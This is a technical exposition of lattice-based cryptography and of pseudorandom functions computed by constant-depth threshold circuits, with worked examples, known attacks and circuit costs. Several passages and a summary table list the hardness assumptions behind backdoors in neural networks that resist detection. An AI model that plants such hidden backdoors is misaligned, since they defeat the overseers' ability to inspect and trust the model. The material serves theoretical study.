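Learning with errors (LWE) hides a secret vector s of n numbers modulo a prime q. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the number

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q,

where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. With q = 13, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 7), the exact value is 12 + 35 = 47, or 8 modulo 13, and an error of 1 makes it 9. Without errors, a little over n samples would reveal s by elimination. But elimination multiplies equations and adds them together, and the errors soon grow until they cover the whole range from 0 to q − 1. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these samples from pairs in which b is random.

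In 2005, Oded Regev gave a strong reason to believe this. A lattice is the grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating, to within a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice. Random instances of LWE are therefore at least as hard as the worst instances of that lattice problem. Factoring has no comparable guarantee, and some numbers are much easier to factor than others.

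Ring-LWE replaces the vectors with polynomials that have n coefficients. The most common version uses a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n, which means that n is a power of two and multiplication follows the rule Xⁿ = −1. One random polynomial then gives n equations, which makes keys much shorter. But the coefficients of these equations are shifted copies of each other with some signs flipped, and this regularity might help an attacker. Module-LWE uses short vectors of such polynomials, and the length of the vector is its rank k. LWE without this regularity is called unstructured.

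A PRF must return the same output for the same input, so it can't add fresh noise each time. Learning with rounding instead scales ⟨a, s⟩ down to a smaller modulus p and rounds it to a whole number, so the rounding error replaces the noise.

Continuous LWE uses real numbers. Each sample is a vector y with independent Gaussian entries and the value γ⟨y, w⟩ + e modulo 1, where w is a hidden direction of length 1, γ is a fixed scale and e is a small random error. Cryptographers have proved that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would yield one for ordinary LWE. The continuous version suits neural networks because many training methods begin with Gaussian weights.

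### Sparse directions and obfuscated programs

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse PCA problem, the attacker has to tell whether the data are pure Gaussian noise or noise with extra variance along one hidden direction that has only a few nonzero coordinates.

Part of the evidence that detecting sparse directions is hard comes from the planted clique problem. The problem starts with a random graph on n points, in which each pair is joined with probability one half. The task is to detect whether someone has then added all the links among k secretly chosen points, so that they form a clique. In some parameter ranges, an efficient detector for sparse directions would also detect planted cliques. A random graph on a million points has no clique much larger than 40, while known efficient methods need a planted clique of about 1,000 points.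 Researchers know of no efficient method for detecting a planted clique of 200 points.

The planted clique assumption gives weaker protection than LWE. Searching all groups of a few times log n points finds the clique in quasipolynomial time. Counting the links also distinguishes graphs with a planted clique from those without one, with a small advantage proportional to k²/n. For a clique of 200 points among a million, the advantage is about 0.01. That isn't negligible, so a proof from planted clique cannot by itself establish that a backdoor is undetectable in the strict sense.

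Cryptographers assume that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. It rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell which of two equal-sized programs with identical behavior was the original. iO alone does not imply that anything is hard, because if P = NP, an obfuscator could replace each circuit with the first of its smallest equivalents in some fixed ordering. Proofs that use iO therefore also assume that one-way functions exist.

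Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, but a quantum computer would break one of these, which concerns special elliptic-curve groups. Cryptographers have also proposed constructions from lattices, but attacks have refuted the assumptions behind several of them.

### The quantum attack on ring-LWE

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the results. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers.

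According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time for rank k over power-of-two cyclotomic rings of degree n is n raised to the power log n times a polynomial in k. For fixed rank this is quasipolynomial, n^(O(log n)). The best earlier attacks took time roughly exponential in n. If n goes from 1,024 to about a million, n^(log₂ n) grows from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ grows from 2¹⁰²⁴ to more than 2^1,000,000.

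The attack is useless against the encryption standards now in use, whose rings have degrees of only 256, 512 or 1,024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). CIRG estimates that using it to break even the smallest versions of the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Both standards also gain security by raising the rank while the degree n stays at 256, and the attack slows down sharply as the rank rises. But theorems about TC0 let n grow without limit, so only the growth rate of the attack's running time matters for them.

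In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson concluded that ring-LWE and module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". That is a sensible verdict for anyone choosing a cryptosystem, but the theorems that assume ring-LWE need different strengths of assumption, and the attack affects them differently. The three at stake are all results of Arunachalam and colleagues on quantum learners:

- Their main theorem, that no polynomial-time quantum learner can learn TC0, needs ring-LWE to resist only polynomial-time quantum algorithms. The new attack is slower than polynomial, so the theorem keeps its premise, with little margin. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future.
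- The stronger theorem, which rules out quasipolynomial-time learners for TC0, has lost its premise for power-of-two rings, since the attack itself runs in quasipolynomial time.
- The result for AC0 is in the worst position, because its lattice problem has a dimension d of only a power of log n, for n input bits. The attack takes d^(O(log d)) steps, which is less than n raised to any fixed positive power. An attacker could break the function in less time than it takes to read a modest number of examples.

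The published attack does not cover rings outside the power-of-two family, so one could restate the last two theorems for those rings. But few cryptographers would now put much confidence in the hardness assumption for those rings.

None of this weakens ring-LWE against classical predictors. Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the models searched, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

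Qian's weak PRF in TC0 relies on the assumed hardness of unstructured lattice problems, so it is still believed secure against quantum attackers who see classical random examples. Ding, Jain and Komargodski have built PRFs that are secure under ordinary LWE even when attackers choose their queries, but these PRFs are in NC1, which may be larger than TC0.

### Classical algorithms slightly faster than exponential

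Other algorithms from autumn 2026 run on classical computers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment takes 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0, even when each clause has only three variables. OpenAI's model refuted it in October with an algorithm that counts such a formula's satisfying assignments in subexponential time.

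Consequences for cryptography followed within weeks:

- Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^(o(1))*, used the same counting method to prove that an algorithm without randomness can factor any N in fewer than N^ε steps, for every ε > 0 and large enough N. The previous bound was about N^(1/5).
- Researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, according to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.
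- Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack on ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. When the noise takes only a few values, it runs in about 2^(n/√log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent.

A fast algorithm for formulas does not necessarily find a PRF's key quickly. To use one, an attacker first writes the whole computation as a formula, with roughly one variable per gate. If the circuit has λ² gates, a running time slightly below 2^(λ²) is still far longer than trying all 2^λ keys would take, so Smart's attack needed an unusually compact formula.

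The gains also don't appear at any practical input size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Unstructured LWE also has a slightly subexponential attack, which does not depend on OpenAI's result. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves a running time of 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for certain ranges of noise and modulus. The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly and is only about 3 at n = 1,000,000,000.

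These running times are all far above 2^(nᵋ) for a small ε, so the assumptions behind the TC0 results survive against classical attackers, including the stronger attackers considered in the natural proofs argument.

The table lists the assumption each result needs and the fastest kind of attack on it as of December 2026.

| Assumption | Results that need it | Fastest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions | Backdoors built from digital signatures, undetectable with black-box access | None efficient in general |
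| Factoring | PRFs in TC0 (Naor and Reingold); hardness of learning TC0 on random inputs (Kharitonov) | Polynomial, quantum |
| DDH | PRFs in TC0 (Naor and Reingold); hardness of learning ReLU networks with six hidden layers from queries (Chen and colleagues) | Polynomial, quantum |
| Ring-LWE | PRFs in TC0 (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen); hardness of quantum learning for TC0 and AC0 (Arunachalam and colleagues) | Quasipolynomial, quantum, for power-of-two rings |
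| Unstructured LWE | Weak PRF in TC0 (Qian); hardness of learning depth-two threshold circuits on special inputs (Arunachalam and colleagues) | Slightly subexponential, in some ranges |
| Learning with rounding | Hardness of learning ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers from examples (Chen and colleagues) | None efficient |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Hardness of learning ReLU networks with three hidden layers from examples (Daniely and Vardi) | None efficient |
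| Continuous LWE | Backdoors in models with random cosine features, undetectable with white-box access | None efficient |
| Sparse PCA | Backdoors in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, undetectable with white-box access | Quasipolynomial, for planted clique |
| iO and one-way functions | Backdoors in obfuscated deeper networks, undetectable with white-box access | Depends on how one builds iO |

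### Pseudorandomness without assumptions

Researchers can prove pseudorandomness without unproven assumptions if they restrict the tester enough. Chattopadhyay, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials*, did this for testers that are constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and parity gates.

They started from a fixed function with no key. Split the input into k blocks of ℓ bits (with ℓ odd), take the majority of each block, and output the parity of the k majorities. They proved that a polynomial of degree d with outputs 0 and 1 agrees with this function on at most a fraction

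1/2 + ½·(4d/√ℓ)ᵏ

of all inputs. A single majority leaves the polynomial a modest advantage, and taking the parity of k of them shrinks it exponentially. With d = 10, ℓ = 6,401 and k = 100, the excess over one half is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound extends to the circuits because, as Razborov and Smolensky showed in the 1980s, a low-degree polynomial can imitate a small constant-depth circuit with parity gates on almost all inputs.

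Chattopadhyay and colleagues used this hard function to build a pseudorandom generator, then used the generator to build a PRF. The PRF hashes its input to pick an entry in a long pseudorandom table, which the generator produces from a short key. If the tester is a constant-depth circuit of size s that makes n-bit queries, a key whose length is a power of log(ns/ε) keeps the tester's advantage below ε. The proof doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

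The keyless function is a constant-depth threshold circuit, with one layer of majority gates followed by the two-layer circuit for parity. The bound on its predictability holds for every circuit in the restricted class, including one whose designer knows every weight in the network. But these predictors, small constant-depth circuits with parity gates, are too weak to compute the majority of n bits, so they could not run even the network's first layer. For predictors with polynomially more compute than the network, every known proof still needs an assumption.

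## How a fixed-depth threshold circuit computes a pseudorandom function

In the PRF of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, the generator turns a string s into two strings of the same length, G₀(s) and G₁(s). The key is the starting string. For each input bit, the function replaces the current string s with G₀(s) if the bit is 0 and G₁(s) if it is 1. Each replacement depends on the one before, so the depth grows with the input length. The first PRFs in TC0 avoid this chain because their steps combine into one large product, and a threshold circuit can multiply many numbers in constant depth.

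### The Naor–Reingold function

The steps that merge are exponentiations: raising g to the power a and then to the power b gives g^(ab). Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, use two large primes P and Q, where Q divides P − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo P repeat every Q steps. The key is a list of random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ modulo Q. For an input x = x₁…xₙ, the function is

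f(x) = g^(a₀ · ∏ aᵢ) modulo P,

where the product runs over the positions i with xᵢ = 1.

For a toy case, take P = 23 and g = 2, whose powers modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, and let the key be (3, 5, 7).

| Input x₁x₂ | Exponent modulo 11 | Output modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 2³ = 8 |
| 01 | 3 × 7 = 21, or 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or 12 |
| 10 | 3 × 5 = 15, or 4 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 11 | 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, or 6 | 2⁶ = 64, or 18 |

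Numbers this small offer no security. An attacker can list the eleven powers of 2 and look up the exponents behind the first three outputs, which are 3, 10 and 4. The fourth exponent must be 10 × 4 ÷ 3 modulo 11. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves remainder 1. The exponent is therefore 10 × 4 × 4 = 160, which leaves remainder 6, and the attacker can predict the fourth output, 18, without asking for it. If P has 2,048 bits and Q has 256, no publicly known classical method can recover the exponents in a feasible time.

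The order of the group, Q, has to be prime. Suppose g generated all 22 nonzero numbers modulo 23. A power of g would be a perfect square modulo 23 exactly when its exponent was even, and a product is even if any of its factors is. On a long random input, at least one of the selected aᵢ would almost certainly be even, so nearly every output would be a square. Only about half of a random function's outputs are squares, and anyone can test for squares quickly, so the function would be easy to distinguish from a random one.

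The outputs of f look like random group elements, which differ slightly from random bits, so a final hash converts them to bits that look random. When Q is 256 bits long, a standard hash with a random key turns each output into 128 bits. For nearly every key, the hash of a random group element has a distribution within 2⁻⁴² of uniform.

### Two products in constant depth

The circuit first computes the exponent y = a₀ · ∏ aᵢ modulo Q. The key numbers are constants in the circuit, and the i-th input bit selects either aᵢ or 1 as a factor.

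The second step computes g^y. Squaring g repeatedly would again require a long chain of steps, so the designer computes g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on in advance and builds them into the circuit. The bits of y select which of these powers to multiply. In the toy case the stored powers are 2, 4, 16 and 3. Input 11 gives y = 6 = 4 + 2, so the circuit multiplies 16 by 4 to get 64, which reduces to 18 modulo 23. Input 01 gives y = 10 = 8 + 2, so it multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12.

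Both steps therefore multiply polynomially many numbers and then divide with remainder. Threshold circuits can do both operations in constant depth, using remainders modulo small primes as described earlier, so f is in TC0. The theorem covers circuits with the key and the stored powers built in. In a neural network, these constants would be among the weights.

Stacking general-purpose circuits for two products and two divisions takes at least fourteen layers. Naor and Reingold reduced this to five by using what the designer knows in advance:

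- Every possible factor is a constant, so the circuit can store its remainders modulo the small primes.
- The circuit doesn't need y itself. It is enough to find small numbers rᵢ with y = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …, where the mᵢ are constants, because g^y is then the product of the powers g^(mᵢrᵢ), and each of these can come from a small table.
- P is fixed, so the circuit can store the remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on modulo P, which makes the last division shallower.

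Krause and Lucks brought the depth down to four in 2001. They also showed that depth two is too shallow for any PRF.

### Why the outputs look random

The proof arranges the outputs of f as the leaves of a tree, although the circuit never builds one. The root is labelled g^(a₀). At step i, a node labelled h gets a left child labelled h and a right child labelled h^(aᵢ). The path from the root that goes left for each 0 in x and right for each 1 ends at a leaf labelled f(x). In the toy case, the root is 8, the next level is 8 and 16, and the leaves are 8, 12, 16 and 18.

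Let H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ be a sequence of functions. In Hⱼ, the labels on level j are independent random group elements, and the labels on lower levels follow the rule already given. H₀ is f, because only the root label is random, and Hₙ is a truly random function, because all the leaf labels are independent and random. If a tester can tell f from a random function, it can also tell Hⱼ₋₁ from Hⱼ for some j.

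Hⱼ₋₁ and Hⱼ differ only in how they label the children of nodes on level j − 1. In Hⱼ₋₁, each node on that level has a random label g^b, and its children have labels g^b and g^(aⱼb). In Hⱼ, the children have labels g^b and g^c for an unrelated random c. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, it is hard to tell g^(aⱼb) from g^c.

One difficulty remains. A DDH challenge consists of a single triple g^a, g^b, g^c, in which c is either ab or random, while the tester may visit thousands of nodes that all share the same aⱼ. Victor Shoup suggested a way to turn one challenge into many. Pick random numbers d and e, and compute

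(g^b)^d · g^e and (g^c)^d · (g^a)^e.

The exponents are b′ = bd + e and c′ = cd + ae. If c = ab, then c′ = ab′, so the new pair has the same hidden relation. Otherwise b′ and c′ are random and independent, which again requires Q to be prime. Repeating this with fresh d and e gives as many pairs as the proof needs, either all genuine or all random.

An algorithm that attacks DDH can use the tester as a subroutine. It picks a level j at random, uses the unknown a as aⱼ, and chooses aⱼ₊₁, …, aₙ itself. It answers each query using the pair for the query's first j − 1 bits, and creates pairs only for the nodes that the tester reaches. If the tester's advantage is ε, this algorithm breaks DDH with advantage ε/n. For 128-bit inputs and ε = 1/2, that advantage is 1/256.

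The loss does not depend on the number of queries, which is unusual for this kind of proof. The remaining advantage would be about 2⁻⁴⁸ if the loss included a factor for 2⁴⁰ queries, as it would in the standard argument for the older tree construction.

### The factoring version

Naor and Reingold gave a second function, which is secure if factoring is hard. Let N be the product of two large primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and let g be a random square modulo N. The key contains two numbers for every input position, aᵢ,₀ and aᵢ,₁, and a random bit string r. The circuit multiplies the n numbers that the input selects, raises g to that product modulo N, and outputs the parity of the answer's bits at the positions where r has a 1. The circuit again computes two products, followed by a parity, so this function is also in TC0.

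The proof steps through the tester's queries rather than the input bits. Suppose the tester can distinguish the answer at some input z from a random bit. The attacking algorithm receives a challenge with n unknown exponents and puts them in the n positions of the key that z selects. It chooses the other n exponents itself. Every other query differs from z in at least one bit, so it uses at least one exponent that the algorithm chose, and answering it never requires the product of all n unknown exponents.

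Breaking the function therefore amounts to computing g^(a₁a₂…aₙ) when g raised to the product of any proper subset of the aᵢ is available on request. Shmuely, and later Biham, Boneh and Reingold, proved that an algorithm for this task would also factor N. For the last step, Goldreich and Levin proved that if a value is hard to compute, the parity of a random subset of its bits is hard to guess. The advantage in this proof shrinks in proportion to the number of queries.

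### Rounding in place of noise

A quantum computer could break both functions, so cryptographers looked for a PRF in TC0 based on LWE. LWE's noise was the obstacle, because a PRF can't draw new noise for each answer and has far too many inputs to store a noise value for each.

*Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) introduced learning with rounding for this purpose. It multiplies the exact product ⟨a, s⟩ by p/q and rounds to the nearest whole number modulo p. With q = 13 and p = 3, the values 7, 8, 9 and 10 all become 2, so if the exact value is 8, an error of 1 in either direction does not change the result.

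This is also why the rounded values are secure. Rounding a noisy LWE sample gives the same result as rounding the exact value, unless the sample falls so close to a boundary that the noise could have pushed it across. So an algorithm that could tell rounded products from random numbers could also tell LWE samples from random numbers, by rounding them first. If no error is larger than B, a random number falls too close to a boundary with probability at most (2B + 1)p/q. With B = 10, p = 2 and q = 2¹⁰⁰, that is less than 2⁻⁹⁴. For the probability to be negligible, q must exceed pB by more than any polynomial factor.

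With a as the input and s as the key, this gives a weak PRF. For testers who choose their inputs, Banerjee and colleagues built two kinds of function. The first kind has two random matrices for each input bit, and the bit selects one of them. The function multiplies the selected matrices in pairs, rounds the products, and repeats until one matrix is left. An input of k bits takes log₂ k of these steps, which puts the function in TC1, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

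The second kind rounds only once, at the end:

F(x) = round(A · S₁^(x₁) · S₂^(x₂) ⋯ Sₖ^(xₖ)),

where A is random, each Sᵢ is a secret with small entries, and Sᵢ⁰ means that the function leaves Sᵢ out. The proof imagines a version of F that adds fresh noise after every multiplication. LWE then makes each intermediate result look random, much as DDH did for each level of the tree. The real function contains no noise, and rounding hides the difference as long as the accumulated noise stays small compared with q.

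The secrets can be matrices or ring elements (the polynomials of ring-LWE, with the rule zⁿ = −1). Only the ring version has been proved to lie in TC0. In general, TC0 can multiply a long list of matrices only if TC0 equals NC1. Preprocessing might help because the matrices in F are fixed in advance, but Banerjee and colleagues could place the matrix version only in TC1.

Ring elements are easier because each one splits into n separate numbers. For a suitable prime q, the polynomial zⁿ + 1 has n roots modulo q, and a ring element is determined by its values at these roots. To multiply two elements, the circuit multiplies their values at each root. For example, with n = 2 and q = 5, the roots of z² + 1 are 2 and 3. At these roots, 1 + z has the values 3 and 4, and 2z has the values 4 and 1. The products are 12 and 4, or 2 and 4 modulo 5. These are the values of 3 + 2z, which equals (1 + z)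 · 2z under the rule z² = −1. A long product of ring elements therefore becomes n products of numbers modulo q. A threshold circuit computes these in parallel, converts the results back into coefficients by taking weighted sums, and rounds.

The ring version needs a very large modulus. Noise from the first multiplication gets multiplied by every later secret, so q has to be at least about (r√n)ᵏ for k input bits, where r is the typical size of the noise, with some further factors on top. If r is about √n, this comes to nᵏ. For 128-bit inputs and n = 1,024, q would have 1,280 bits, and known lattice attacks are fast when q has more bits than the ring has dimensions. Raising n to about a million restores the security, but q then has 2,560 bits. One ring element takes up 336 megabytes in the form that the circuit uses, and the 129 elements of the key take up 43 gigabytes. (The slower tree of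 matrix products gets by with much less. In an example with steps of about √n between successive moduli, its largest modulus for 128-bit inputs is about n⁴.)

In the asymptotic theory, hashing a long input down to slightly more than log n bits allows a smaller q. The number of possible hashes still exceeds every polynomial in n, so collisions are rare, and q then only has to exceed every polynomial in n. Banerjee and colleagues conjectured that much smaller moduli are also secure, because the noise appears only in the proof and an attacker never sees it. But if k is far larger than q and the secrets are random, their product will probably be zero at every root, and the function will return 0 on the all-ones input. Choosing only invertible secrets prevents this.

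This construction uses a power-of-two ring, the kind that the quantum attack of November 2026 targets, so it too has little security margin left against quantum attackers.

### A weak PRF from general lattices

Unstructured lattices have no known quantum attack of that kind. The simple weak PRF that rounds ⟨a, s⟩ is based on them and is in TC0, but its security proofs require either the very large modulus or a limit on the number of samples. Qian avoided both requirements by rounding differently.

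The key is a nonzero vector s of N numbers modulo an odd prime q, and the input is a random table M with d rows and N columns, where d is larger than q. The function has four steps:

1. Compute v = Ms modulo q, which is a list of d numbers.
2. Form a second list w of ordinary whole numbers. The first entry is v₁ + v_d and the last is −v_(d−1). Every entry between them is vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁, plus v_d if j is at most q.
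3. Divide each entry of w by q and round down.
4. Add up the results and output the sum modulo q.

For example, let q = 3, d = 4 and s = (1, 2), and let the rows of M be (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then v = (2, 0, 1, 2) and w = (4, 0, 3, −1). Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives 1, 0, 1 and −1, so the output is 1. These steps only add and compare numbers of polynomial size, which takes a constant number of threshold layers. The key can also be part of the circuit's input, because the circuit needs no precomputed powers.

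The security proof depends on a fixed public vector J chosen so that adding J to v always raises the output by 1. In the example, J is (2, 1, 0, 1), and adding it to v gives (1, 1, 1, 0) modulo 3, for which the output is 2. Every v is therefore the sum of a vector with output 0 and some multiple of J. If LWE noise were spread evenly over the vectors with output 0, rounding would remove it exactly, so no sample could fall on the wrong side of a boundary.

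Real LWE noise follows a bell curve, so it does not have this form. Qian showed how to give it nearly this form by applying a random linear map and a random shift to each block of samples, both chosen without seeing the noise. The more samples the tester sees, the more accurate the map must be. But the map appears only in the proof, so q, d and N do not depend on the number of samples.

The function is only a weak PRF because an attacker who can choose inputs can use J to recover the key. The attacker puts J in the first column of M and zeros everywhere else. Then v = s₁J, and the output is s₁, the first entry of the key. Doing the same for the other columns reveals the whole key in N queries. In the example, two queries return the key's entries, 1 and 2.

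### From weak to strong

One possible repair is to hash each input before applying the weak PRF, so that chosen inputs look random. The hash adds little depth, but nobody has proved that the result is secure for every weak PRF. The known versions need extra assumptions or rely on the hash behaving like an ideal random function.

*Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) gives a conversion from a weak PRF W to a PRF, with a proof of security. It uses the tree of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, with W in place of the generator. The key contains a starting string and, for each level of the tree, λ random strings r₁, …, r_λ. A hash first turns the input into a short list of numbers between 1 and λ. At each level, the next number j in the list selects rⱼ, and the function replaces its current string y with W(y, rⱼ), where y serves as W's key. The attacker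 never sees the strings rⱼ, so it cannot choose W's inputs by choosing the function's input.

If W has logarithmic depth, a tree with a growing number of levels would be too deep for NC1. The conversion avoids this by shortening the strings at each level, from λ bits at the first to √λ at the second, λ^(1/4) at the third, and so on. The logarithm of the length halves each time, so the total depth is at most about twice that of the first level.

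The strings near the bottom are too short to be secure keys, so the proof cannot rely on their security. Suppose a tester makes λ³ queries, which form fewer than λ⁶/2 pairs. Two hashed inputs agree in their first six numbers with probability λ⁻⁶, so with probability at least one half, all the queries have reached different nodes after six levels. The strings at those nodes still have polynomial length, λ^(1/64) bits, and the security of W up to that level implies that they look random and independent.

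Below that point, Ding and colleagues only need to preserve randomness. They add a random pad to W's key and combine the pad with the output, so that for any fixed rⱼ a uniformly random key gives a uniformly random result. Some queries may fail to separate, so they run several independent copies and combine the outputs with bitwise exclusive or, which works if at least one copy is good.

Their weak PRF from LWE keeps the noise instead of rounding it away, and uses a very shallow circuit to compute noise that follows a bell curve. The modulus then only has to exceed the noise by a small power of n. Together with the conversion, this gives a strong PRF in NC1 from ordinary LWE. They obtained others from computational Diffie–Hellman, the assumption that g^(ab) is hard to compute from g^a and g^b, and from learning parity with noise, which is similar to LWE but works modulo 2.

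The conversion does not turn Qian's function into a strong PRF in TC0, because the circuit's depth has to grow with λ. A tree with a fixed number of levels has only polynomially many leaves, so a tester could find two inputs that share a leaf. Using log log log λ levels is enough to prevent this. That is only 3 levels when λ is 2²⁵⁶, so the obstacle is slight in practice.

| Function | Assumption | Can the tester choose inputs? | Circuit class |
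|---|---|---|---|
| Naor and Reingold, first version | DDH | Yes | TC0 |
| Naor and Reingold, second version | Factoring | Yes | TC0 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, ring elements, rounded once | Ring-LWE | Yes | TC0 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, matrices | LWE | Yes | TC1 |
| Qian | Worst-case problems on general lattices | No | TC0 |
| Ding and colleagues | LWE | Yes | NC1 |

None of these papers contains or cites a strong PRF in TC0 whose security follows from the hardness of problems on unstructured lattices. The closest alternative that Ding and colleagues list is a TC0 function by Applebaum and Raykov. Its security relies on a stronger version of Oded Goldreich's assumption about functions in which each output bit depends on a few input bits, rather than on lattices or factoring.

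### What the circuits cost

The Naor–Reingold function takes fairly little computation on an ordinary processor. With 128-bit inputs and a 256-bit Q, it needs at most 128 multiplications modulo Q and 255 modulo P. Computing it in constant depth requires much more. Banerjee and colleagues wrote that this takes "extensive preprocessing and enormous circuits", and they regarded the earlier low-depth PRFs mainly as a proof that such functions are possible.

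The second product makes the circuit large. If P has 2,048 bits, this step multiplies up to 256 numbers of that length, and the result can have 524,288 bits. Representing it by remainders takes about 31,000 small primes, the largest above 360,000. For each prime, the circuit adds up to 256 exponents, and the sum can take tens of millions of values. A shallow design like the parity circuit, with one gate for each possible value, needs roughly a trillion gates in total. Extra layers would reduce that number considerably.

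The lattice functions do not solve the problem. The only strong one in TC0 has the 43-gigabyte key, and Qian's parameters are too large for any computer to store. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledged that even their more practical versions were far less practical than functions designed without a security proof, such as the AES cipher.

AES suggests what a small pseudorandom network could look like. For a fixed 128-bit key, each of its ten rounds consists of table lookups on eight bits at a time and, except in the last round, parities of five or seven bits. A threshold circuit can compute all of this with about 50,000 gates in 38 layers. No reduction connects the security of AES to a simpler problem, so confidence in it comes from more than 25 years of public attempts to break it. AES also has only a few fixed key sizes, so the asymptotic definition of a PRF does not apply to it. Miles and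 Viola have proposed similarly designed families of functions in TC0 whose size can grow, but their security has not been proven from a standard assumption either.

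## Predicting a network when its weights are known

Anyone who holds the weights of a network that computes a pseudorandom function (PRF) also holds the key, because the designer had to store it among them. The argument from pseudorandomness to unpredictability breaks at this point. Written out, it goes:

1. If decisional Diffie–Hellman or a similar problem is hard, some threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size compute PRFs.
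2. Neural networks of fixed depth can compute the same functions.
3. No efficient algorithm predicts a PRF's output on a new input noticeably better than by guessing.
4. So no algorithm predicts these networks at a materially lower cost than running them.

The third statement is true only of algorithms that lack the key, so the conclusion follows for a customer who sees only inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can predict every output by running the network. The conclusion could still be true for that person, but it would then be a claim about how much computation the prediction takes, and the definition of a PRF sets no minimum on that amount.

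The Naor–Reingold network is a counterexample. Its constant-depth version has roughly a trillion gates, but a predictor doesn't need constant depth. Someone who reads the key out of the weights can compute the same outputs on an ordinary processor with at most 383 modular multiplications, or a few million machine instructions.

Predicting a network more efficiently might mean taking less time per input, using a shorter description, or doing less work to learn a summary such as the average output. A network may allow one of these improvements but not another, so each version of the claim needs its own proof.

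### Less time per input

Proving that a network has no faster predictor would require showing that every algorithm for its function takes nearly as long as the network does, including algorithms written by someone who has studied the weights for years. The lower bound could not be superpolynomial, since the network itself runs in polynomial time. For a network with n³ gates, one might try to rule out algorithms that take n² steps.

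The security of a pseudorandom function (PRF) does not guarantee that predicting a network with known weights takes as many gates as the network has. Suppose a network computes a PRF n times, using a circuit of n² gates each time, and outputs the majority answer. The network has about n³ gates and its outputs are as pseudorandom as before, but anyone who reads the design can discard all the copies except one. The PRF itself can also be small. Fan, Li and Yang proved in 2022 that if PRFs exist, some need only slightly more than 2n gates for n input bits. They also proved that no PRF can use noticeably fewer than 2n, so pseudorandomness guarantees only that the computation takes about two gates per input bit.

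Even the bare Naor–Reingold formula can be computed faster. A predictor can divide the 128 input bits into 16 blocks of eight and store all 256 possible products of key numbers for each block. It can build similar tables for the powers of g. Together, the tables take about 2.2 megabytes and reduce the multiplications needed for each output from 383 to 46.

Known general lower bounds on computation are too weak to fill the gap. An algorithm that takes T steps can be turned into a circuit with about T log T gates, so a lower bound on circuit size would give one on time. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that any function in NP needs circuits of more than linear size. For functions in P with n inputs, the best lower bound is about 3.5n gates, which *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues,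 2026) credits to Mishra and Santhanam. If a network has 1,000 inputs and a million gates, a bound of that strength wouldn't rule out a replacement with 3,500 gates.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². But the problems in its proof involve simulating arbitrary programs step by step, and nobody knows how to do that in constant depth.

Slightly better bounds exist for functions in E^NP, the class of problems that a machine can solve in exponential time given instant answers to questions in NP. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) explains how these bounds follow from the fast counting algorithms of autumn 2026. Suppose a small circuit could produce any requested bit of the solution to an exponentially long formula. A checker could guess that circuit, use three copies of it to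 look up the values of the three variables in any clause, and count the violated clauses with the fast algorithm. A count of zero would prove that the formula has a solution. This would solve certain problems faster than a hierarchy theorem allows, so the small circuit cannot exist.

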